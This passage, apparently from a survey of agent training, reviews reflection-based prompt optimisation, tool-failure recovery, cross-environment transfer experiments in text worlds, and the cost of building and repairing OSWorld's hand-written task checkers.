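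- MiniHack is a dungeon game drawn in text characters. The reflector trained on finding the exit of a small room, eating, wielding a weapon and wearing an item. The test types were crossing a dark room, reading, putting on an item and zapping.

These are new task types in a familiar environment, and some are close to the old ones. For example, cooling a potato differs from heating it mainly in the appliance used. Still, the reflector had not been trained on cooling tasks, and in one printed example it identified that the actor was having trouble cooling a potato and suggested considering the fridge.

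### Results on the held-out types

Shalev and colleagues trained a separate reflector for each benchmark and batch size, and ran the loop ten times per task type. The table gives the actor's average success rate with the best prompt from each run.

| Held-out type | Starting prompt | Untrained, k = 3 | Trained, k = 3 | Untrained, k = 5 | Trained, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cool and place | 13.3% | 42.4% | 49.2% | 38.8% | 48.0% |
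| Place two objects | 27.7% | 34.6% | 42.5% | 28.3% | 41.2% |
| Dark room | 35.0% | 48.4% | 51.9% | 42.8% | 48.1% |
| Read | 29.1% | 34.7% | 38.4% | 32.2% | 40.0% |
| Put on | 24.8% | 26.6% | 30.0% | 22.8% | 34.1% |
| Zap | 10.4% | 18.8% | 14.1% | 23.1% | 27.8% |

The trained reflector did better than the untrained one in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception was zapping with batches of three, where the trained reflector's prompts scored 14.1% and the untrained reflector's scored 18.8%. Zapping was the hardest type, and three attempts may not include a success for the reflector to learn from.

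The reflector could write useful instructions even without training. On cooling tasks with batches of three, its instructions raised the success rate by 29 points, and training it added another 7. Several of the other gains from training are only three or four points, which is too small to distinguish reliably from chance with ten runs.

The comparison with the starting prompt also somewhat overstates the reflectors' gains. The published score for the best of ten prompts comes from the same validation tasks used to select it, so a prompt that did well on those tasks by chance keeps its inflated score. This raises the results of both reflectors but not the score of the starting prompt, so the comparison between the two reflectors is fairer.

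Shalev and colleagues argue that the reflector kept improving its prompts after the first four turns of the loop, the only ones covered in training. Six of the ten turns come after turn four, so about 60% of the best prompts would fall there if all the turns were equally good. The actual share was lower, at 45% to 55% in ALFWorld and roughly a third in MiniHack. Stronger evidence is that a quarter of the best ALFWorld prompts with batches of three came at turn ten, when chance alone would give about a tenth.

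### From the dungeon to the household

In the hardest test, reflectors trained only in MiniHack had to work in ALFWorld, which has different observations and permitted actions. Shalev and colleagues report no test of transfer from ALFWorld to MiniHack.

| ALFWorld type | Untrained, k = 3 | MiniHack-trained, k = 3 | Untrained, k = 5 | MiniHack-trained, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 89.1% | 86.6% | 87.8% | 83.4% |
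| Examine under a lamp | 66.2% | 64.6% | 61.5% | 73.1% |
| Clean and place | 56.7% | 39.6% | 50.7% | 57.8% |
| Heat and place | 25.0% | 19.4% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| Cool and place | 42.4% | 27.6% | 38.8% | 34.0% |
| Place two objects | 34.6% | 25.4% | 28.3% | 35.0% |
| Average | 52.3% | 43.9% | 48.2% | 54.0% |

With batches of five, the MiniHack-trained reflector beat the untrained one on four types and lost on two. With batches of three, it lost on all six by an average of more than eight points, so training in one environment had made it worse at giving advice in another.

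Shalev and colleagues attribute the failure to sparse rewards. A smaller batch makes it more likely that all eight candidate prompts score zero, which gives GRPO no training signal. That may be the cause, but the same reflector had improved results on three of the four held-out MiniHack types, so what it learned in training helped with new dungeon tasks but hurt with household ones.

The success with batches of five is also less clear than it first appears, because the untrained reflector did worse with five trajectories than with three. The MiniHack-trained reflector averaged 54.0%, only slightly above the untrained one's 52.3% with three trajectories, and most of that lead comes from heating tasks. A reflector trained on other ALFWorld tasks did considerably better than the MiniHack-trained one on the two task types for which both have scores. With batches of five, it scored 48.0% against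 34.0% on cooling and 41.2% against 35.0% on placing two objects.

In-context Training also needs ALFWorld's success signal, even when the reflector has never trained there. The reflector's input includes whether each attempt succeeded and how much reward it earned, and the program uses the same signal to choose the best prompt. Using the reflector with new software would therefore require a checker for the practice and validation tasks. Once the prompt is finished, the actor can follow it on further tasks of that type without a checker.

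Shalev and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of validation tasks may not exist in practice. The agent would then have to keep revising its prompt without knowing which version was best. They leave open whether the prompts would stay useful over a long period.

### Why reflection works better in some environments

In *R3L*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured in four settings how often a reflection leads to a better attempt. In their method, the model reviews its own attempt, judges whether it succeeded and names the turn where it first went wrong. The program then returns to that turn, and the model continues from there with its diagnosis in view.

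The program deletes the diagnosis before training on the result, so the model learns to take the corrected actions without the advice that produced them. The update excludes the steps before the restart, since both attempts share them, and gives successful attempts extra weight so that a large number of failures doesn't outweigh them.

In one example, the agent had to put a keychain in a dresser. It circled among the same few places for 25 steps and ran out of time. It then wrote a reflection that said it had never looked at armchair 2 and recommended searching every possible location systematically. On the retry, it found the keychain on armchair 2 and finished in eight steps. Training on that attempt could teach the agent to search places it has missed, or just to try armchair 2 in that room.

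The table shows the share of retries that scored higher than the first attempt, averaged over training. DAPO is a set of mathematics problems, and ScienceWorld is a simulated laboratory.

| Model | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 64.7% | 23.7% | 13.5% | 16.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.8% | 31.6% | 9.2% | 10.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.9% | 36.5% | 19.6% | 27.1% |

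Because WebShop and ScienceWorld give partial credit, a retry can score higher than the first attempt and still fail, so these figures are not quite rescue rates.

For Qwen2.5 7B, a retry was twice as likely to help in ALFWorld as in WebShop. Shi and colleagues explain that household failures usually come from separate wrong actions, which are easy to identify and replace, whereas shopping involves a long process of searching and matching that improves gradually. Reflexion's original agent had the same difficulty with WebShop. But the results for Llama 3.2 3B were reversed, with 12.8% in ALFWorld and 31.6% in WebShop, so the environment can't be the whole explanation.

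Retries succeed much more often when the model restarts from the turn where it went wrong. Shi and colleagues compared the model's choice of turn with labels from people and another model on 100 failed attempts per environment. Late in training, Qwen2.5 7B came within one turn of the labelled mistake in 76% of the ALFWorld cases. Retries in those cases succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 43% when the model restarted from the wrong place. In WebShop, the success rates were 51% and 14%. About half of the WebShop retries failed even when the model had located the mistake, so knowing where an attempt went wrong is often not enough to know what to do instead.

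They also compared R3L with ordinary GRPO and with their own adaptation of Reflect, Retry, Reward, which, unlike the original, trains on the corrected attempts as well as the reflections. The scores below are for Qwen2.5 7B and include partial credit.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 93.3% | 70.9% | 37.8% |
| Adapted Reflect, Retry, Reward | 94.2% | 72.3% | 35.6% |
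| R3L | 94.8% | 75.7% | 40.3% |

The ScienceWorld results are the most relevant to generalisation because they come from 13 task types that were not among the 17 used in training. On these tasks, R3L scored 2.5 points higher than GRPO, while the adapted method scored lower than GRPO.

This kind of training can also lower a model's scores on other mathematics benchmarks. After the adapted method trained Qwen2.5 7B on DAPO, the model's score on new DAPO problems rose from 33.7% to 39.6%, but its score on GSM8K fell from 85.3% to 76.5%, and its score on a set of 500 competition problems fell from 61.2% to 53.2%. R3L also uses reflection but raised all three scores, so the harm depends on the training method.

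Shi and colleagues tested only tasks with a verifiable answer or outcome. In the mathematics experiments, even the guidance for a retry came from comparing the attempt with the correct answer, though the guidance described only the type of error.

### Learning to recover when tools fail

An agent can notice many mistakes without a checker, because a tool that times out or rejects a password usually returns an error message. In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to handle such failures and then tested it with tools and tasks it hadn't practised on.

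They first ran agents on nine existing benchmarks and collected 24,510 error messages, which they sorted into eight families. Unavailable servers accounted for 33.6% of the matches, permission problems for 17.9% and timeouts for 14.7%. The right response depends on the error, since waiting and trying again may solve a server problem but repeating the same request won't help an agent that lacks permission.

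Training then had three stages:

1. An AI system built 557 simulated services, such as a hotel-booking service and a database of academic papers. Each came with 60 tasks and programs to verify them. Every time an agent used a tool, the simulator had a 20% chance of replacing the result with an error. A model compared successful and failed attempts at the same task and wrote 1,170 recovery rules.
2. The agent, Qwen3 8B, practised recovering from its own mistakes with the relevant rule in view. Dong and colleagues kept the attempts that the verifier accepted, deleted the rule, and fine-tuned the agent on the rest of the record. They also included cases in which a simulated user corrects the agent.
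3. The agent continued with reinforcement learning, making a quarter of its attempts in services with injected errors. An additional training signal favoured the actions that the same model found more likely when it could read the recovery rule.

On five tool-use benchmarks, the trained agent averaged 58.6, compared with 40.2 for the original Qwen3 8B and 44.7 for the same model with Reflexion. EnvScaler, an agent of the same size trained on many ordinary simulated services, is a better comparison for judging the value of recovery training. It scored 50.9, and Agent-Reflex's reinforcement-learning tasks came from it, so learning to reflect cannot account for all of the 18-point gain over the original model.

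A sixth benchmark, AgentNoiseBench, adds faulty tool results and confusing user messages to two of the other five. Dong and colleagues didn't use its tasks or types of interference in training. Agent-Reflex scored 29.1 and the original model 12.3. The interference threw Agent-Reflex off course in 28.5% of attempts, compared with 56.1% for the original model and 44.8% for EnvScaler.

The evidence that Agent-Reflex resists interference better than the original model, rather than just being more skilled overall, comes mainly from the half of the benchmark that covers deliveries, shops and travel. In that half, Agent-Reflex kept 70% of its normal score under interference, while the original model kept only 39%. In the customer-service half, Agent-Reflex kept 74% of its score, falling from 62.1% to 45.9%, and the original model kept 77%, falling from 26.2% to 20.2%.

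Among the types of faulty tool result, the agent's advantage was largest on misleading ones, which look normal and contain no error code. The agent can detect such a fault only by comparing the result with what it already knows about the task, a habit that doesn't depend on any particular tool.

Agent-Reflex needs the recovery rules and a checker only during training, which used a verifier for every task to select the recoveries the agent learned from. Dong and colleagues warn that the rules come from a fixed snapshot of the services, so developers may have to extract them again when the tools change.

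## Training in one environment and testing in others: two controlled studies

The reflector that Shalev and colleagues trained in a dungeon game gave better advice about household tasks in one setting and worse advice in another. That experiment covered one pair of environments and never changed the agent's own weights. Two studies from early 2026 tested more environments, using ordinary reinforcement learning. They trained an agent on the success signals of one environment, then measured its performance there (held-in) and in other environments (held-out). Xi and colleagues found small average gains in the held-out environments, while Liu and colleagues found losses.

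### Small gains across five environments

Xi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using GRPO with eight attempts per task. Their five environments all work through text:

- WebShop, the simulated store;
- SearchQA, where it answers questions with the help of a search engine;
- TextCraft, where it makes Minecraft items from ingredients;
- ALFWorld, the simulated household;
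- BabyAI, a grid of rooms where it follows instructions such as "go to the yellow ball".

The table gives the 7B model's scores, averaged over eight attempts at each test task. Held-in scores are in bold. WebShop and BabyAI give partial credit, so their scores are not pure success rates.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Held-in gain | Mean held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
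| Nowhere (starting model) | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 | | |
| WebShop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** | +21.8 | −3.2 |

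With one more decimal place, the averages of the last two columns are

held-in: (57.91 + 14.93 + 47.25 + 65.44 + 21.79) / 5 = 41.46

held-out: (4.75 + 5.91 + 6.65 + 3.13 − 3.23) / 5 = 3.44

The 3B model gained 50.7 points in the held-in environment, where it had a success signal, and less than a tenth as much, 3.3 points, in the held-out environments.

Even that small average depends heavily on one test environment. The 7B model's BabyAI score rose by an average of 10.6 points after training in a different environment, while the average held-out gain across the other four environments was only 1.7 points. SearchQA scores hardly changed, and ALFWorld scores fell by 1.4 points. Xi and colleagues suggest that BabyAI and TextCraft are easy to transfer to because they need little background knowledge. SearchQA and ALFWorld require strict phrasing of actions and give little feedback on errors.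 For example, ALFWorld responds to every invalid command with "Nothing happens."

The largest gain between two environments came from training on SearchQA, which raised the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1. A plausible explanation is that both environments reward good searching. In one example from Xi and colleagues, the untrained model pastes the customer's whole request into the shop's search bar and gets a page of irrelevant products, while the SearchQA-trained agent searches for the key details and picks the right item. An agent trained in ALFWorld had not practised searching of this kind, and in SearchQA it repeated nearly the same query until it failed.

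### When training does harm

Training in BabyAI cut the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues attribute the drop to the list of available actions that BabyAI shows at every step. They think the agent came to depend on this list and could no longer reliably produce valid actions in WebShop, which does not provide one.

This explanation is incomplete at best. The 3B model trained on the same lists, and its WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4. The 7B model improved slightly in TextCraft and ALFWorld after BabyAI training, although neither environment provides a list in this study.

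The harm recurred when training in BabyAI came second in a sequence. An agent trained in TextCraft scored 38.3 in WebShop, and further training in BabyAI reduced that to 23.0. But an agent first trained in WebShop kept its score of 86.4 there after training in BabyAI.

Agents also failed in different ways outside their training environment. Xi and colleagues had GPT-5 mini sort the failed attempts into eight types. In WebShop, contradictions and forgotten steps made up 4.3% of failures by agents trained there and 21.9% of failures by agents trained elsewhere.

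### From easy tasks to hard ones

Results were far better within a single environment. Xi and colleagues split each environment's tasks into easy and hard according to the untrained 7B model's scores, trained one agent on each half, and tested both. These are the 7B model's scores on the hard tasks:

| Environment | Before training | Trained on easy tasks | Trained on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
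| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 |
| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 |
| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 |
| Average | 22.6 | 62.4 | 67.6 |

Training on easy tasks raised the hard-task score by 39.7 points, compared with 45.0 points for training on the hard tasks themselves. A developer who could write checkers only for the easy half would still get 88% of the gain on hard tasks.

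The contrast with the 3.4-point gain across environments suggests that much of what these agents learned was how one environment works: which commands it accepts, where useful information appears and when a task is over. All tasks in that environment, easy or hard, share these facts, but another environment may share none of them. The agents also needed fewer turns. After training on easy BabyAI tasks, the 3B model averaged 4.2, down from 10.8.

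Xi and colleagues recommend training on easy tasks before hard ones. That order gave the best overall score in five of their ten combinations of model and environment, so the benefit is less consistent than the recommendation implies.

### Training in sequence and on a mixture

If transfer is weak, a developer can train the agent in each environment where it will work, but each round of training may erase what the agent learned in the previous one. Xi and colleagues took 7B agents that had finished training in one environment and trained them in a second, for all 20 ordered pairs of environments.

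The agents forgot little of the first environment, where their score fell by 2.0 points on average. The largest loss was 9.3 points, in TextCraft after training on SearchQA, and several agents lost no points.

Training in the first environment gave agents no lasting advantage in the second, though. The two-stage agents scored 2.3 points lower on average than agents trained only in the second environment, and scored higher in only 5 of the 20 pairs. Xi and colleagues describe the two-stage agents' final scores as matching or exceeding the others', which is slightly more favourable than their complete results.

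Adding a second training environment also did little to improve scores in the three environments the agent had still not seen. The average gain over the starting model was 3.8 points, compared with 3.4 after training in one environment. The order of training could make a large difference for a particular pair of environments. An agent trained on BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 40.6 in TextCraft, while one trained in the reverse order scored 25.0. Xi and colleagues think the first order worked better because BabyAI gives detailed feedback and SearchQA is stricter, so the agent moved from easy to hard.

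They also trained agents in all five environments, either one after another or on a random mixture of tasks. Both approaches reached similar final scores, and the order of the environments in the sequence made little difference. This result is useful for anyone who has checkers for every environment they care about, but it doesn't show transfer because no environment was held out.

Five environments may also be too few to show the effect of breadth. *EnvFactory* (2026) compared pools of 50, 75 and 85 tool-use environments and found that models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters did better on a separate tool-use benchmark as the pool grew, with diminishing returns. CUA-Gym applies the same idea to computer use, with machine-written checkers for 110 environments.

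### Losses across four environments

Liu and colleagues at Meta used Llama 3.1 8B and four environments. WebShop and ALFWorld also appear in the other study. The remaining two were ScienceWorld, the simulated laboratory, and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes a box to a target on a small grid without getting it stuck.

The original Llama almost never succeeded in WebShop or ScienceWorld. A score near zero can't fall, so Liu and colleagues prepared two starting checkpoints (saved versions of the model) that had something to lose:

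- Checkpoint V1 had 20 steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop, which brought its success rate there to 34.4%. It still scored only 3.1% in ScienceWorld, so they left that environment out of the V1 experiments.
- Checkpoint V2 had supervised training on expert demonstrations from ScienceWorld, along with attempts that V1 had made in ALFWorld and WebShop.

They then trained each checkpoint in one environment for 150 steps with GRPO. They ran every experiment three times and averaged the scores of the last four saved checkpoints, which makes their results steadier than a single final score. The table shows success rates for V2, with held-in scores in bold.

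| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | ScienceWorld | Held-in gain | Mean held-out change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (V2) | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% | | |
| ALFWorld | **82.5%** | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% | +60.6 | −6.7 |
| WebShop | 17.0% | **67.0%** | 9.0% | 13.8% | +28.7 | −4.7 |
| Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | **49.8%** | 13.0% | +35.7 | −3.7 |
| ScienceWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | **38.2%** | +20.2 | −2.2 |

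All 12 held-out scores fell. The average held-in gain was 36 points, and the average held-out loss was a little over 4. Starting from V1, the held-in gain was about the same, but the held-out loss averaged 9.5 points. Most of that loss came from WebShop, where the success rate fell from 34.4% to about 15% after training in either ALFWorld or Sokoban.

### Two properties that went with smaller losses

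Liu and colleagues wanted to know why some training environments did less damage than others. They identified two properties and measured both by having V2 make 128 attempts in each environment.

State information richness is the amount of information the agent has to process at each step, measured as the average number of characters in the text that describes the state.

Planning complexity is the difficulty of assembling a long sequence of actions that reaches the goal. The measure is the average number of steps per attempt, with a limit of 50. A failed attempt counts as 50 steps, however it ended. If an agent solves one task in 10 steps and fails three others, the average is (10 + 50 + 50 + 50) / 4 = 40.

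| Training environment | Characters per state | Steps per attempt | Mean held-out change from V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | −6.7 |

The two environments that did the least damage score high on both measures. WebShop has long pages but needs little planning, since the agent mostly goes through products until one fits. ALFWorld needs more planning but describes its rooms briefly. Liu and colleagues argue that an agent develops more general abilities when it has to pick out relevant facts from a long description and plan many steps ahead.

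Realism mattered less, and resemblance between environments did not determine transfer. V2's success rate in ScienceWorld fell to 10.0% after ALFWorld training but only to 13.0% after Sokoban training, although ALFWorld is much more like ScienceWorld. Agents in both walk between rooms and open, pick up and use objects, with similarly worded commands, while a Sokoban agent only moves up, down, left or right.

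Training does seem to transfer better when two environments require the same kind of activity, such as searching or bargaining, which is a closer relation than similar wording or an equally realistic setting. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model in each of six social environments and tested it in all of them. The two largest gains across environments were between two that both involve haggling over a price. Training in the first raised the score in the second from 0.174 to 0.491, and training in the second raised the score in the first from 0.318 to 0.502. The gain from SearchQA to WebShop fits the same pattern, since both involve searching.

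With only four environments, many other properties could produce the same ranking, and both measures are crude. Because failures count as 50 steps, the planning measure largely reflects how often V2 failed. It ranks the environments in the same order as V2's failure rate does (Sokoban, ScienceWorld, ALFWorld, WebShop), so it may measure difficulty for this model more than the length of the plan. Liu and colleagues print a Sokoban state with 26 objects, whose names and coordinates take up about 400 characters. The average character count of 3,114 presumably includes the puzzle's rules, which the prompt repeats at every step and the agent doesn't need to work through again.

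Agents that learned more generally forgot more, but the amount of learning doesn't fully explain the differences between environments. ALFWorld produced the largest held-in gain and the largest loss from V2, and ScienceWorld produced the smallest of both. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of more learning by training for longer. In ScienceWorld, going from 150 to 240 steps raised the held-in gain from 20.2 to 41.8 points and the held-out loss from 2.2 to 4.0. After 300 steps in Sokoban, the held-in gain had almost doubled to 68.4 points, more than ALFWorld's, but the average held-out loss was 4.7 points, compared with ALFWorld's 6.7.

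### Adding irrelevant details

To test for causation, Liu and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to the text that the agent read during training, and kept the tasks, permitted actions and rewards the same. In ALFWorld the sentences described extra objects, such as a cracked bowl or a greasy sponge, with about 25 objects per state in V1. In WebShop they described advertisements and unsuitable products, and in Sokoban they described objects outside the reachable area, such as a leaking pipe beyond a wall. In V2, only half the attempts included the extra text, so that the tasks didn't become too hard to learn.

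| Start | Trained in | Tested in | Without extra details | With extra details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | ALFWorld | WebShop | 15.2% | 23.8% |
| V1 | ALFWorld | Sokoban | 14.0% | 11.2% |
| V1 | WebShop | ALFWorld | 10.8% | 17.8% |
| V1 | WebShop | Sokoban | 12.8% | 11.0% |
| V1 | Sokoban | ALFWorld | 20.5% | 21.2% |
| V1 | Sokoban | WebShop | 15.0% | 24.8% |
| V2 | ALFWorld | WebShop | 30.5% | 30.3% |
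| V2 | ALFWorld | Sokoban | 9.8% | 11.0% |
| V2 | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | 10.0% | 12.5% |
| V2 | WebShop | ALFWorld | 17.0% | 25.8% |
| V2 | WebShop | Sokoban | 9.0% | 11.8% |
| V2 | WebShop | ScienceWorld | 13.8% | 15.5% |
| V2 | Sokoban | ALFWorld | 20.0% | 20.8% |
| V2 | Sokoban | WebShop | 34.0% | 37.0% |
| V2 | Sokoban | ScienceWorld | 13.0% | 13.0% |

The held-out score rose in 11 of the 15 comparisons, and the average change was +2.8 points. Held-in scores stayed roughly the same. The extra details mostly made held-out losses smaller. Only V2 after WebShop training beat its starting checkpoint in a held-out environment, rising from 21.9% to 25.8% in ALFWorld.

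The intervention is good evidence that the text an agent reads in training affects how well it keeps its other skills. It is weaker evidence for the effect of richness itself, because irrelevant objects such as greasy sponges teach an agent to ignore things, whereas a laboratory full of useful equipment requires it to take many things into account. The experiment also does not test the planning half of the theory, as Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*.

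### Thinking aloud and prior supervised training

In the main experiments, the agent wrote out its reasoning before each action. Liu and colleagues also trained and tested agents that gave only the action. After training in ALFWorld without written reasoning, V1 had a held-in success rate of 77.0%, compared with 73.0% with reasoning. But its WebShop success rate was 0.8%, compared with 15.2% with reasoning. For V2, the WebShop rates were 1.0% without reasoning and 30.5% with it.

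Held-out scores were lower without reasoning in 13 of 17 comparisons. Liu and colleagues conclude that an agent without reasoning learns shortcuts that work only in its training environment. That fits the ALFWorld result, where the agent lost none of its score in the household environment but almost all of it in the shopping environment. However, the agents also had to do without reasoning during the test, which may explain part of the difference. Liu and colleagues give no score for the starting checkpoints without reasoning, so some of the drop might have been present before training.

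Supervised training beforehand seems to have helped V2 retain more of its skill in other environments than V1 did. Sokoban training reduced V1's WebShop success rate from 34.4% to 15.0%, but V2's only from 38.3% to 34.0%. WebShop training reduced V1's ALFWorld success rate from 25.8% to 10.8%, and V2's from 21.9% to 17.0%. V2's supervised data included examples from both WebShop and ALFWorld. These were the model's own attempts, and Liu and colleagues hadn't removed the failures, so even unfiltered practice seems to have helped.

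The pattern reversed on Sokoban, which was not in the supervised data. After WebShop training, V1's Sokoban score barely changed, from 12.5% to 12.8%, while V2's fell from 14.1% to 9.0%. Supervised training protected the skills it covered but left others more likely to decline. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) found a related weakness in a tool-use test. When the domain changed, an agent trained by reinforcement learning kept 96% of its accuracy, while one trained by supervised fine-tuning kept 72%.

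### Why one study found gains and the other losses

Much of the disagreement comes from where the models started. V1 had trained in WebShop for only 20 steps when training moved to another environment. The agent that then trained in ALFWorld ended with a WebShop success rate of 15.2%, much lower than V1's but still better than the original Llama's near-zero rate. Xi and colleagues started from released Qwen models that they hadn't trained in any of the environments, so those models had no recently learned skill to lose. In their two-stage experiments, the agents did have such a skill, but they had learned it over a full course of training and retained it.

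The starting point can't explain everything, because V1 also lost 15 points in ALFWorld, where it had never practised. The choice of environments is another cause. Most of the 7B model's held-out gain came from BabyAI, which Liu and colleagues didn't use. Both studies used ALFWorld and WebShop, but only Liu and colleagues' versions list the permitted actions at every step. Training on ALFWorld raised Qwen2.5 7B's WebShop score by 5.7 points and lowered V2's by 7.8.

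The model family may also matter. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained a Qwen3 and a Gemma 3 model on the same mathematics data and found that their scores moved in opposite directions on many other tasks.

Training length is a weaker explanation. Longer training increased the losses in Liu and colleagues' experiments, but Xi and colleagues also trained their agents until they stopped improving, and those agents' held-in gains were at least as large.

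The two averages, +3.4 and −4.4, are also closer to each other than to the held-in gains of around 40 points. *SEAL* (2026) reports held-out changes between these two averages. In its tool-use experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning raised three models' held-in scores by 3.5 to 16.8 points and changed their held-out averages by about one point. In all three studies, training on the success signals of one environment or benchmark had little effect on scores in the others, and whether that effect was positive or negative depended on the set-up.

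### What small models in text worlds can show

Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters are small enough to train dozens of times. This allowed Xi and colleagues to test every pair of environments, and Liu and colleagues to repeat each run and change one ingredient at a time. Such experiments can show that a large gain in one environment can come with no gain, or a loss, in another. They can also identify a particular cause, such as training without written reasoning.

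These results are a poor guide to which environments will help which others in a different model. Between the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5, the effect changed sign in 6 of the 20 pairs, including the one from BabyAI to WebShop. The results are therefore unlikely to hold for a model a hundred times larger.

The average transfer might also grow with model size. These small models often failed in a new environment because they couldn't produce a valid command or remember what they had done, which could hide any more general skill they had learned. Ritchie and colleagues found that a 122-billion-parameter model trained only on office tasks gained 5.8 points on a software-engineering benchmark. But larger models don't always adapt better. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) changed how the environment responds to an agent's actions, and Qwen3 32B lost 37.7% of its score, compared with 29.3% for the 8B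 version.

Transfer could be weaker or stronger in real software than in these environments. A text world describes its state in about 3,000 characters and accepts a short list of commands, so an agent can't misread an icon or click beside a button. These experiments therefore don't test whether training reduces such errors elsewhere. But most desktop programs share menus, dialogue boxes and keyboard shortcuts, whereas a household simulator and a web shop have almost no commands in common. Skills learned in one desktop program might therefore transfer to the next better than these results suggest.

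## OSWorld: what hand-written checks cost and where they can exist

Before an agent can learn from success signals in real software, somebody has to turn that software into an environment and write checks for whether each task succeeded. OSWorld is an unusually well-documented attempt to do this by hand. Xie and colleagues released its 369 tasks in April 2024. Of these, 268 use a single program and 101 use several. The tasks involve ordinary programs such as Chrome, the Thunderbird mail client, the GIMP image editor and the LibreOffice spreadsheet. Most of the tasks came from forums, tutorials and how-to sites, and 84 came from older benchmarks.

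Thirty of the tasks are impossible, for example because a real user had asked for a feature that the program doesn't have. An agent passes these by declaring that the task can't be done, so an agent that declared every task impossible would score 8.1%. That is higher than the 5.3% GPT-4V scored from screenshots alone when OSWorld came out.

### One checker taken apart

The earlier task of saving a web page as a PDF without margins shows how much a checker has to specify. OSWorld's documentation includes the task's whole configuration file. The set-up commands start Chrome with a debugging port (a channel through which another program can inspect the browser), forward that port so that outside programs can reach it, and open a particular blog post. The getter looks on the desktop for a file with the exact name Chrome would give the page by default. A function called "compare_pdfs" then scores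 that file against a new PDF that the program makes from the same address.

Each part depends on an assumption. The expected filename comes from the blog post's title, so if the blogger changed the title, Chrome would save the page under a new name and the getter would not find it. Making the reference afresh protects the checker against edits to the text, but not against a changed title. Nothing in the file checks the margin setting directly, so an agent that forgot the margins fails only if the comparison function detects the difference. The file also includes a flag for routing traffic through a proxy, because the site may ban the computer's address, and lists the chance that the page will change as "medium".

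Other checkers need deeper access to a program. Xie and colleagues opened debugging ports in the VLC media player and wrote extensions for the code editor VS Code. For Thunderbird, they mention reverse-engineering tools that decrypt account information. Some answers, such as a paper's citation count, change from day to day, so a script looks up the current value during scoring.

OSWorld's 369 tasks needed 134 different evaluation functions, or one for every two or three tasks. A function that tests whether a picture has become darker can't be used to check a mail filter. A developer who adds a new program to the benchmark can reuse the virtual machine and the general file-reading code, but has to write most of the program-specific functions from scratch.

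### Building the tasks and repairing them

Nine computer science students spent about 1,800 hours on the tasks over three months, or 4.9 hours per task. Setting up the initial state took about an hour of that, and writing and testing the checker took about two. Most of the rest went to finding suitable tasks and double-checking them. Two students other than the task's writer attempted it to look for mistakes. People who had never used the software took a median of 112 seconds to complete a task, so building a task took roughly 150 times as long as doing it.

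The students spent more than 400 hours on four rounds of checks before the release, but over the next 15 months outside organisations including OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot AI reported about 300 faults. According to *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), by XLANG Lab, which maintains OSWorld, the repairs took about ten people roughly two months. If they worked full time, that is around 3,200 hours, far more than the original construction took. If they worked half time, it is still nearly as much. The lab concluded that "providing reliable rewards consumes more human resources than we imagined".

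| Kind of fault | Example | How the team dealt with such faults |
|---|---|---|
| The website changed | Speedtest.net removed the data export that a task asked for | Checked web addresses instead of page code, and flagged tasks likely to change |
| The website blocked the agent | Budget.com added a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out robots | Used proxies, or switched to a similar site |
| The dates ran out | A reservation task needed dates that were no longer available | Extended booking periods from four months to eight or more |
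| The software loaded slowly | A set-up script moved the cursor down eight lines before the document had opened | Made the script wait for the document |
| The instruction was ambiguous | "Fill all blank cells" could mean the whole sheet or one range | Added exact ranges, formats and file paths |
| The checker rejected a valid solution | An agent double-spaced two paragraphs but not the empty line between them | Accepted several results |
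| A task marked impossible was possible | An agent changed the VS Code background with an extension | Added alternative solutions, or limited some tasks to built-in features |

The website faults will keep appearing over time, however careful the original authors were. The mistakes in the bottom three rows were already there at release, despite four rounds of checking. The students hadn't anticipated every way an agent might interpret a request or carry it out. One task required joining two data files but included no instructions about the header rows, so the repaired checker has to accept every reasonable way of handling them.

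The true number of faults was probably higher than 300. XLANG Lab found that most people who discovered a fault had no reason to report it. Some instead altered the tasks on their own machines, occasionally to get a higher score. These changes made published results hard to compare.

Some problems can't be fixed permanently. For example, eight tasks use Google Drive and may fail to start when the computer's network address changes. Xie and colleagues let developers exclude these tasks and report results on the remaining 361.

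### How often a failure is not a failure

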